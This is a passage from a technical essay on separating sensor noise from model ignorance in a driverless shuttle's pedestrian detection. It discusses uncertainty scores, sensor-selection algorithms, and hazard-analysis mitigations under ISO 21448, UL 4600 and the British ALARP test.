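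A lack of improvement is harder to interpret. Adding an input cannot raise the average noise for an ideal model, so if the two-sensor detector does worse, the problem is in what it learned. If it does no better, either the thermal images add nothing or there were too few image pairs to learn from. Repeating the comparison with half the pairs would help to tell these apart. If the two-sensor detector compares better with all the pairs than with half, collecting more would probably help.

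Switching off a sensor in a finished system measures how heavily the trained model relies on that sensor, so it cannot replace the second training run. *Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on a classifier that recognises warehouse workers' activities from three motion sensors on their bodies. With all three sensors, the classifier scored 69.6 out of 100 on a measure that balances misses and false alarms. Replacing the data from the left, trunk or right sensor with zeros lowered the score by 20, 33 and 26 points respectively. These losses add up to about 80 points, more than the whole score, so they cannot be the separate contributions of the three sensors. A model trained from the start with two sensors would have learned to make better use of them.

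### Repeating the measurement

On the dark path, an engineer could park the shuttle, ask a colleague in a dark coat to stand still in front of the hedge, and record 100 frames. Averaging the frames reduces photon noise, so if people can find the colleague in the averaged image but not in any single frame, photon noise hid him. The detector's output on the averaged image is less reliable evidence, because the detector was trained on noisy single frames and may not work well on a smooth average. In the same test with the woman in the cape, the frames would be sharp and the detector would still miss her in all 100.

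Getting the same wrong answer 100 times does not prove ignorance, however, because fog and a dirty lens also persist from frame to frame. The engineer therefore has to change physical conditions one at a time, for example by wiping the lens or adding a lamp, and record again. Answers that vary do not prove noise either, because a badly trained network may switch between "person" and "nobody" over tiny differences that an ideal model would ignore. If the annotators find the colleague easily in every frame while the detector's answers vary, the cause is ignorance.

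### Uncertainty scores from the network

All these tests take time and staff, so engineers would like the network to report the cause itself. There are two common kinds of score. The first, which is supposed to measure noise, is a predicted variance. A network that estimates distance gives a second output $v$ alongside its estimate $m$, and training minimises the average of

$$\frac{(y-m)^2}{2v} + \frac{1}{2}\ln v$$

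where $y$ is the true distance. For a given $m$, the best $v$ is the average squared error. Suppose the true noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the network's estimates are also consistently 2 metres too short for people in wheelchairs. The network will learn a variance of $1 + 2^2 = 5$ for them. The score then labels all of it noise, although better training could remove four-fifths.

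Disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained networks is supposed to measure ignorance. For a yes-or-no question, it is the entropy of the networks' average probability, which is the total uncertainty, minus the average of their individual entropies, which counts as noise. If two networks both give a 50% chance that a person is present, the total is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero, so the whole bit counts as noise. If one gives 10% and the other 90%, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.53 bits count as ignorance and 0.47 as noise.

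Both scores depend only on the current inputs and the trained networks, so the operator cannot tell from them which new sensor would help. For an image of the hedge, the scores would be the same whether the operator was considering a thermal camera or a second cable carrying the same picture.

Bickford Smith and colleagues object that the disagreement score is an unreliable estimate of how much uncertainty more training data would remove. It relies on the model's own predictions of future data, which are poor when the model has had little data. For example, someone who considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next flip, of which 0.28 bits are reducible according to the formula. More flips will remove none of the uncertainty if the coin is in fact fair, and eventually all of it if the coin has two heads. The 0.28 bits is a reasonable average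 over all possible coins, but it is far from the correct value for either of these.

In their own simple experiments, the error was large with little data and shrank as data accumulated. They also cite earlier studies in which assuming that all the uncertainty would disappear would have been more accurate than using the score. They still find the score useful for choosing which examples to label next, where it beat total uncertainty, but that is a narrower use than deciding whether a camera has reached its limit.

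### How far the two scores overlap

If a model's noise and ignorance scores rise and fall together, comparing them reveals little about the cause of a failure. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took inputs from 13 real datasets and generated the outputs from known families of functions with known noise, so they knew the right answer. They then compared how each of 17 methods ranked the cases by noise and by ignorance.

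The rank correlation between the noise and ignorance scores, which is 1 when both put the cases in the same order, ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 depending on the method. At 1.00, the two scores were effectively the same. For a standard ensemble of neural networks, the correlation was 0.36. The true noise and the true ignorance had a correlation of 0.42, with ignorance measured as the spread of functions that fit the data. Some of the correlation between the scores therefore comes from the problem itself, because noisy cases are often also hard to learn.

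Scores can be inaccurate even when their overlap is realistic. Across the methods, noise scores correlated with the truth at 0.42 to 0.86, but ignorance scores at only 0.16 to 0.69. Wizgall and colleagues found that most ignorance scores largely missed the model's systematic errors, such as those of a network too small for its task, which can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low. They tested models that predict numbers from tabular data, so the exact figures may not carry over to images.

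Studies of images give conflicting results. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that the two scores overlapped much more than the true quantities did on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.048 between the scores for object detection on tracking video. On CIFAR-10H, Paplhám and colleagues found that the true quantities had a correlation of 0.87, so highly correlated scores would be correct there.

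A more useful test is whether separate scores for noise and ignorance improve decisions. Paplhám and colleagues identified two image collections on which noise and ignorance clearly differed, and tested how well each method chose which images to leave unanswered. Compared with using a method's better score alone, combining its two scores typically brought its choices only 4% closer to the best possible on one collection and 9% closer on the other. They also used the true ignorance to choose which images to label for further training. On most of the collections this did no better than choosing at random, and often worse, so even a perfect ignorance score would not be a reliable guide to which data to acquire.

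### The ALMA algorithm

Hoarau and colleagues nevertheless base their algorithm for requesting data, ALMA (Active Learning with Multi-modal data Acquisition), on this comparison. ALMA starts with the cheapest kind of measurement, or modality.

1. The model produces a conformal set, a list of answers that are still plausible. A separate batch of labelled examples fixes how long the list must be to include the truth in, say, 95% of cases on average.
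2. If the set contains a single answer, ALMA accepts it and stops.
3. Otherwise ALMA compares the ignorance score with the noise score. If ignorance is at least as high, it adds labelled examples similar to the case and retrains the model.
4. If noise is higher, it takes the next modality, which is usually more expensive.
5. It repeats these steps until one answer remains or no modalities are left. If several answers still remain, it gives no prediction.

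Hoarau and colleagues tried this on hospital records with eight possible diagnoses. The cheapest modality held basic facts such as age, weight and blood pressure, the second added blood tests, and the third added microbial cultures. The table shows recall, the share of patients with each disease whom the model identified.

| Disease | Basic record | With blood tests | With cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
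| E. coli infection | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| Pseudomonas infection | 0% | 1% | 30% |
| Alcoholic cirrhosis | 1% | 59% | 62% |
| Hypertension | 21% | 30% | 27% |
| Hyperlipidemia (high blood fats) | 77% | 66% | 67% |

The E. coli row is what the theory predicts when a new measurement carries the missing information. The theory concerns an ideal model's average uncertainty over all patients, so the fall for hyperlipidemia does not contradict it. With only basic facts, the model probably gave many patients this diagnosis by default, finding most of the true cases but mislabelling other patients. Overall accuracy was at most about 50%, so Hoarau and colleagues lowered the target for the conformal sets from 95% to 50% on this dataset.

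On a dataset of insects, a model that used DNA identified the correct one of ten groups 84.5% of the time after 1,000 training examples. A model that used photographs and the place of capture reached only 59.0% after 20,000. This gap overstates the noise in photographs, because the researchers shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and trained the image network for only ten passes through the data.

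The conformal guarantee's 95% target holds on average over all the insects, but not over those for which the model gives a single answer. A shuttle would act on those single-answer cases. The DNA model gave a single answer for 2,353 of the 4,000 test insects and was right on 97.8% of them. The model with photographs and location gave a single answer for only 327 and was right on 89.9% of them.

Step 3 assumes that the two scores are on the same scale and equally important. Hoarau and colleagues state this openly and call it a reasonable default, but it is doubtful for a yes-or-no question. Suppose half of an ensemble favours "person" and the other half favours "nobody", all with equal confidence. The ignorance score reaches the noise score only if each network is at least 89% confident. At 70% confidence, the scores are 0.12 bits of ignorance and 0.88 of noise, so ALMA would add a sensor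 even though the networks disagree about the answer. One of the eight scoring methods they tested has the opposite bias. Its ignorance score is always at least 1, while the entropy of a yes-or-no answer is at most 1 bit, so on the shuttle it would always lead to more training data.

ALMA would probably work well for the man in the dark coat, since a 30% chance of a person would leave both answers in the set and the noise score would dominate. It could fail for the woman in the cape. If every network was confident that nobody was there, the set would contain only "nobody", and ALMA would accept that wrong answer in step 2 without comparing the scores.

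### Requesting a sensor while the system runs

A moving shuttle cannot retrain its detector before it reaches a pedestrian, but it might be able to get another reading. Guo and colleagues built an agent that decides when to do this with the warehouse sensors. For every two seconds of data, it can accept the classifier's answer, request fresh data from one of the three sensors, or hand the decision to another controller. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.10 for a request and 0.30 for a handoff, and the agent picks the action with the lowest expected penalty.

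To predict which sensor would help, they simulated faults such as a dead sensor, lost data and added noise. They then restored each sensor in turn and recorded whether the classifier's answer became right or wrong. A second model learned to predict the benefit of restoring each sensor from the degraded data alone. Because it learned from examples with and without each sensor, it can favour one sensor over another, which the ordinary uncertainty scores cannot do.

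On two people who were not in the training data, the error rate on accepted answers fell from 33.0% to 13.8%. Most of the improvement came from handing over difficult cases. The agent accepted 33.6% of cases, requested a sensor in 8.9% and handed over 57.5%. A simpler rule that used only the classifier's confidence and never requested a sensor had an error rate of 14.7% on accepted answers. The average cost was 0.240 for the agent and 0.250 for the simpler rule, compared with 0.30 for handing over every case.

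The agent's requests to restore sensors had little effect because restoring a sensor rarely changed the result. Restoring a given sensor corrected the answer in 4.5% of trials, made a correct answer wrong in 1.5%, and made no difference in the rest. When restoring a sensor would have helped, the agent ranked the right one first 85% of the time. The agent stopped making requests once the penalty for each one reached 0.20.

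The conditions were also favourable. The agent received a description of each sensor's condition, which a real system would have to work out for itself, and the simulated faults were the same in development and testing. Restoring a broken sensor is easier than adding a new type of sensor, because the classifier had already learned to use all three.

For the shuttle, a handoff would mean slowing down or stopping. If a thermal camera took 0.2 seconds to deliver a reading on request, the shuttle would travel 1.4 metres of its 3.5-metre margin while waiting at full speed, and 0.8 metres of a 10-metre margin at 15 km/h.

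## Assigning mitigations in the hazard analysis

After the shuttle's team has tested whether noise or ignorance caused a missed pedestrian, it has to fill in the mitigation column of its hazard analysis. Analysts usually choose from one list of measures for noise and another for ignorance. The table gives both lists, with an example of each measure on the shuttle.

| Cause | Usual mitigation | Example |
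|---|---|---|
| Noise | Safety margin | Brake at a lower detector score |
| Noise | Sensor fusion | Combine the camera with another sensor |
| Noise | Accepted residual risk | Record that the shuttle will miss some people on dark paths |
| Ignorance | More data | Train on pictures of people in capes |
| Ignorance | Monitoring | Flag images unlike the training set |
| Ignorance | Fallback | Slow down or stop after a flag |

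The entries for ignorance match recent practice. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates a data shift that makes a network miss an object as a high risk, and lists uncertainty estimation and retraining as mitigations. A team may accept low-risk items or just monitor them.

The lists of mitigations for noise and ignorance overlap. Fusion and acceptance both appear under noise, but another sensor can reduce the noise, so an analyst should check what a sensor would do before accepting it. Fusion can also make up for ignorance, as when a thermal camera detects the woman in the cape. Margins can address both causes too. *ATOM-CBF* (2025), a method for controlling robots that rely on learned perception, uses an error margin that grows with the perception module's epistemic uncertainty. A shuttle built this way would keep a greater distance whenever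 its images looked unfamiliar, provided that its uncertainty estimate rose for those images.

### Prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting

Gansch and Adee sort measures by what they do about uncertainty. They adapt a scheme that reliability engineers use for faults.

| Kind of measure | Gansch and Adee's examples | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Simple designs, a restricted operating domain | No service in fog |
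| Removal | Safety analysis during design, observation in service | A monthly review of missed people |
| Tolerance | Sensors with overlapping views, components that detect their own uncertainty | A thermal camera beside the ordinary one |
| Forecasting | Estimates of present and future uncertainty | A decision on whether the remaining misses are few enough for release |

A shuttle that must not drive in fog still has to detect fog, so the rule of thumb that prevention comes first because it makes further measures unnecessary is too optimistic for domain limits. "Tolerance" is also an odd label for adding a thermal camera. The ordinary camera's noise stays the same, so the shuttle tolerates it, but the two cameras together can have a lower noise floor. Whether adding the thermal camera counts as tolerating noise or removing it depends on whether the analysis covers the ordinary camera alone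 or the whole vehicle.

Their scheme also covers ontological uncertainty, which is complete ignorance of something relevant and which they illustrated with a third planet. In another of their examples, a camera's developers assume that it will encounter only cars and pedestrians. The safety analysts doubt this, so they add a third type of object, "unknown". They then build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and tables give the probability of each effect. The table below combines their two sets of numbers.

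| True object | Share of encounters | Output: car | Output: pedestrian | Car or pedestrian, undecided | Output: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 60% | 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Pedestrian | 30% | 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Unknown | 10% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

Gansch and Adee treat the shares of encounters as aleatory uncertainty and the "unknown" row of their table as ontological. The undecided column is epistemic. It holds the probability that the analysts cannot assign because they do not know the classifier well enough, and the classifier never gives it as an output. A pedestrian therefore has between a 90% and a 95% chance of being labelled correctly. The "unknown" row adds up to only 90%, leaving 10% unassigned.

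In 1,000 encounters, the classifier outputs nothing for about 27 cars, 14 pedestrians and 70 unknown objects. Unknown objects make up a tenth of the encounters but nearly two-thirds of these failures, so better training on cars and pedestrians could fix only about 40 of the 110. For the rest, Gansch and Adee recommend studying the domain more thoroughly and extending the model.

The result depends heavily on the 10%, which nobody can measure before the vehicle is in service. If unknown objects made up 1% of encounters, and cars and pedestrians kept their proportions, unknown objects would account for only about 14% of the silent failures. Gansch and Adee therefore favour observation in service for this type of uncertainty. They doubt that tolerance can do much, because engineers can build only limited knowledge into a system. This doubt seems too strong for unknown objects, since a lidar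 can detect something solid on the path without identifying it, but it is fair for unknown conditions that might also impair the lidar.

Fauriat (2026) explains in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that calculation cannot fill this gap because whatever an analyst leaves out of a model does not widen the model's error bars. Fauriat recommends practices such as adversarial review and the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that the project has already failed and works out how. For the shuttle, the team would imagine that it had injured someone and list possible causes, including ones with no row in the hazard analysis.

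### A procedure that records the frame

The usual lists leave out what the analyst assumed to be fixed. A revised procedure starts there.

1. Record the frame beside the hazard: the sensors, their resolution, the number of images behind each decision, the operating domain, the speed and the task.
2. Test how much of the failure comes from noise and how much from ignorance, for example by labelling the same images with and without a reference sensor.
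3. List what could change under six headings: training data, frames, resolution, sensors, speed and domain.
4. Estimate what each change would gain and cost, and subtract any harm it would introduce.
5. Adopt changes until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.
6. Record what remains as residual risk for this frame only, along with the rejected changes and the reasons.
7. Reopen the entry when the frame changes, or when a rejected change becomes cheaper or more effective.

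The third step applies whatever the cause, because a sensor can compensate for what a model has not learned, and training can remove errors that look like noise. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (2025) derives measurable limits on the operating domain by tracing the chain of events that leads to a hazard. For example, if poor visibility leads to a collision, fog density needs a specified limit and monitoring.

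For the fourth step, the team needs to know the gain in the conditions that matter, since an average over all driving can hide it. Adee and colleagues provide a way to estimate this gain. They map how often a lidar system misses objects at each position around a car, and they produce versions of the map for particular conditions, such as partly hidden objects. Comparing two sensors' maps for the same condition would show where each sensor detects objects the other misses.

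*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* counts integration, wiring, calibration, validation, maintenance and software support as part of a component's cost, along with its price. Its framework first discards any design that fails a safety requirement, then compares costs among the rest. The requirements apply separately to each region around the vehicle. A thermal camera facing straight ahead could therefore pass an overall test but fail the requirement for the region that includes the verge, where the man in the dark coat came from.

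Ferreira and Fallahi, who developed the framework, tested it on an invented driverless vehicle. Removing components alone achieved little. Moving sensors and merging functions produced more designs that met the requirements, and the best of these cost 5.55% less than the original. It remained cheaper than the original under all 5,000 sets of cost assumptions they sampled. Because the vehicle and its costs are invented, the trial shows that the method can find savings but does not predict how much a real operator would save.

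Steps 6 and 7 address a weakness in how analysts close entries. In Borg and colleagues' simplified account of ISO 21448, a team records a risk as acceptable if it finds the risk reasonable, and otherwise looks for the causes and, if necessary, modifies the function. A team could record the misses on the dark path as acceptable and leave the entry untouched for years while sensors improved. Burton and McDermid (2023) propose that developers keep the residual risk acceptable while working to reduce the remaining uncertainty, which requires returning to old entries.

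### Three entries for the shuttle

The table applies the procedure to three deviations.

| Deviation | Old mitigation | New mitigation | Hazards the new mitigation brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detection, at night | Treat as noise: brake at a lower score and accept the remaining misses | More night images, wider headlamps, a lower speed after dark, a thermal camera | Misaligned cameras, sensors that disagree, braking for warm objects |
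| Late detection, in fog | Treat as noise: brake earlier | Foggy training images, a top speed that depends on visibility, no service in the densest fog | An undetected domain exit, a shuttle stopped on the path |
| Other than: a man pushing a trolley of parcels, labelled a litter bin | Treat as ignorance: collect pictures of trolleys | A lidar, a rule to brake for any solid object, reviews of conflicting detections | Braking for litter, a size limit that excludes someone lying down |

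For the night entry, the test with a reference sensor attributed about 150 of the winter's 400 misses to epistemic uncertainty, and better training could prevent many of these. Preventing most of the other 250 requires more light, a closer view or a different sensor.

A thermal camera has to stay aligned with the ordinary one. With the thermal camera from the Helsinki recordings, turning it one degree sideways would shift the image by about 7 pixels, half the width of a person 15 metres away. The shuttle would then place that person about 26 cm too far to one side, so someone standing just inside the path could appear to be on the verge beside it. The operator could check the alignment each morning against a heated plate at the depot.

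The two cameras will also disagree. The team could have the shuttle slow down when only one reports a person and brake when both do, but then it would react late to a person that only one of them can detect. If a neural network combines the images instead, it needs an estimate of each camera's reliability before it merges them. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) notes that most driving systems use uncertainty estimates only after the network has made its prediction, too late to keep a corrupted image from affecting it. Needless braking is also a hazard, because it could make standing passengers fall, and the warm air vents along the path could trigger it. Each of these hazards needs its own row in the analysis.

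For the fog entry, the team first has to define "late". *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception, traces some hazards to sequences of wrong frames and argues that developers can work out which sequences are dangerous. At full speed the shuttle has half a second to spare, or 15 images, so a detection is too late if the detector misses the person in more than about 15 images in a row. Suppose it misses people in 80% of foggy images. It would miss someone 15 times in a row in only 3.5% of cases if the errors were independent, but in 80% of cases if the fog caused the same error in every image. The team can't rate this risk from the miss rate for single images alone.

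The old mitigation treats fog as noise, but in Panwar and colleagues' simulation, training on foggy images recovered most of the lost accuracy. The team should therefore start with training and then limit the speed. Suppose that the trained detector is reliable when at least 64% of the contrast remains, as it does at 15 metres when visibility is 100 metres. The reliable distance is then 0.15 times the visibility $V$. If the shuttle keeps its half-second margin on top of its half-second reaction time, its speed $v$ in metres per second must satisfy

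$$v + \frac{v^2}{6} \le 0.15\,V$$

The rule allows 25 km/h at a visibility of 100 metres, just under 16 km/h at 50 metres and about 9 km/h at 25 metres. It is probably cautious, since a nearer person also looks larger, but it works only if the shuttle measures visibility correctly.

The operator might suspend the service when visibility is below 25 metres, which would create a domain exit that the safety case must cover. UL (2023), which publishes UL 4600, a standard for evaluating self-driving vehicles, gives the example of a developer who excludes snow from the domain. The developer still has to argue that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane if snow falls unexpectedly, and also argues, with evidence, that snow is so rare in that location that occasional stops are an acceptable risk. Fog is present for 8% of the shuttle's driving time, and the operator could not argue that fog this dense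 is rare without knowing how much of that time has visibility below 25 metres.

Stopping has risks of its own. Koopman and Widen (2024) cite many reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews in San Francisco, often when a vehicle had stopped to avoid a situation it could not handle safely. If fire engines use the business park's paths, a shuttle parked in fog could delay them.

In the third entry, the man is bent behind a stack of parcels on a trolley. The shuttle's software classifies him as a litter bin and assumes he will stay still, so it plans to pass close by. The usual remedy is to collect pictures of trolleys, but the next unfamiliar object might be a costume or a wheeled stage prop. The man's trolley is an unknown object in Gansch and Adee's sense if the developers never considered it. With the lidar described earlier, a person at 15 metres would return about 300 points,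 so the shuttle could detect a solid obstacle without identifying it.

A full rubbish bag 30 centimetres across would also return about 30 points at that distance, and the shuttle would brake for it. The team could have the shuttle ignore anything lower than 40 centimetres, but it would then also ignore a person lying on the path. It might be better to slow down for low objects until the camera has a closer view, and to save every case where the lidar detects an obstacle and the camera reports a bin. Reviewing these recordings would give the team training pictures of objects it had not thought of, which a random sample of ordinary driving would rarely contain.

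### Justifying the word "irreducible"

The three entries show how a label can hide a design choice. The old entry for the dark path said "Aleatoric, irreducible", which would be true only of one camera, one set of headlamps and one speed, all of which the operator chose. Fauriat calls the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty a decision about where to stop refining. In a hazard analysis, someone should have to defend that decision, and the defence should cover the sensors the operator could have bought.

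The main standards support this to different degrees. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) lists both system modifications and functional restrictions among the measures to improve safety, and its introduction mentions changing the requirements for sensor performance. According to BSI, the British standards body, the design phase includes an analysis to ensure that sensors suit the intended environment. The current edition also added a clause on monitoring vehicles in operation, which is a natural occasion to reopen hazard analysis entries.

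ISO 21448 was not written mainly for machine learning, and *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* notes that the 2019 version lacked strict criteria for problems such as uncertainty. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), goes further, with separate parts on the definition of a model's inputs, architectural measures, and safety requirements that manage uncertainty. An analyst could record the frame under the definition of the inputs and treat a second sensor as an architectural measure.

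UL 4600 puts the burden of proof most directly on the developer. In its announcement of the third edition, UL (2023) explains that the standard does not prescribe lidar or any other sensor. The safety case must argue credibly that the vehicle will detect and classify relevant objects within its operating domain, using whatever sensors it has. A camera's inability to see a person is therefore a reason to change the camera or the domain, and does not excuse the failure to detect him. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient without such a standard at higher levels of automation, including the shuttle's.

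The team needs a rule based on cost for when to stop adding sensors. Physics alone rarely sets a limit, so without such a rule, no noise might ever count as irreducible and the analysis might never end. ISO mentions a suitable rule in a note, which lists "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) among the possible criteria for accepting a risk.

ALARP is a British test. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator, traces it to a 1974 act that requires employers to reduce risks to employees and others "so far as is reasonably practicable". The others would include people on the shuttle's path. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the meaning of the phrase from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave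 out a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE therefore requires a measure even if the sacrifice somewhat exceeds the benefit.

The next table applies the test to the night entry, with invented figures. The operator has 20 shuttles, and each will run for five winters. One in 10,000 missed people suffers a serious injury, which the operator values at £250,000, so each miss costs £25 on average. Costs in the table are per shuttle over the five winters.

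| Measure, in order of consideration | Misses avoided each winter if used alone | Misses avoided after the measures above | Value of the added reduction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More night images for training | 100 | 100 | £12,500 | £3,000 |
| Wider headlamps | 110 | 100 | £12,500 | £2,000 |
| 15 km/h limit after dark | 120 | 60 | £7,500 | £6,000 |
| Thermal camera | 220 | 90 | £11,250 | £20,000 |
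| No service after dusk | 400 | 50 | £6,250 | £150,000 |

The images, the headlamps and the speed limit are worth more than they cost. Ending the service at dusk would cost 24 times its value, so the operator could reasonably reject it. The thermal camera is harder to judge. It would cost 1.8 times its value, or 2.4 times if its needless braking caused £3,000 worth of injuries to passengers. HSE's *ALARP SPC 9* (2025) acknowledges that the general guidelines do not define "gross". Most people would probably not call 1.8 a gross disproportion, in which case the operator has to fit the camera.

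The order of the measures also matters. The thermal camera would be worth £27,500 if the team considered it first, which would easily justify its cost. An operator may take the cheaper measures first and then apply the test to what remains, but should not use the camera's lower value after the headlamps to reject it unless the headlamps have been fitted.

Half of the camera's £20,000 cost is each shuttle's share of £200,000 for labelled thermal images and new tests. An operator with one shuttle would have to pay the full £200,000, so the camera would cost £210,000, nearly 19 times its value. Noise on the same path would be irreducible at reasonable cost for the small operator but not for the large one. If someone published suitable thermal images and test results for free, the camera would cost £10,000, less than its value, and both operators would have reason to reopen the entry.

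The legal basis for favouring safety in this way is open to dispute. SHP, a British magazine for safety professionals, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim that predates the 1974 act. It also reports that Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment in the later case of Baker, said that the gross disproportion test "places an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". If courts weighed costs and benefits equally, the operator could reject the camera because it costs 1.8 times the value of its benefits.

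The cost calculation is easy to manipulate because the operator supplies nearly every number in it. Two limits would help. One is other operators' practice, since inspectors expect current good practice as a minimum for new installations, according to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*. If thermal cameras became standard on night shuttles, an operator ordering new vehicles could not easily use the calculation to justify leaving them out. The other is a safety requirement that cost cannot override, as in Ferreira and Fallahi's framework. The three cheapest measures would leave 140 misses a winter, so if the requirement allowed at most 100, the operator would have to fit the camera or restrict the service whatever the ratio.

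With the thermal camera fitted, the entry for the dark path might read: "About 50 misses a winter remain with an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and wide headlamps, at speeds up to 15 km/h after dark. We rejected ending service at dusk because it would cost 24 times its value. We will reopen this decision if the route, the fleet, the sensors or their prices change, or if we count more than 50 misses in a winter."
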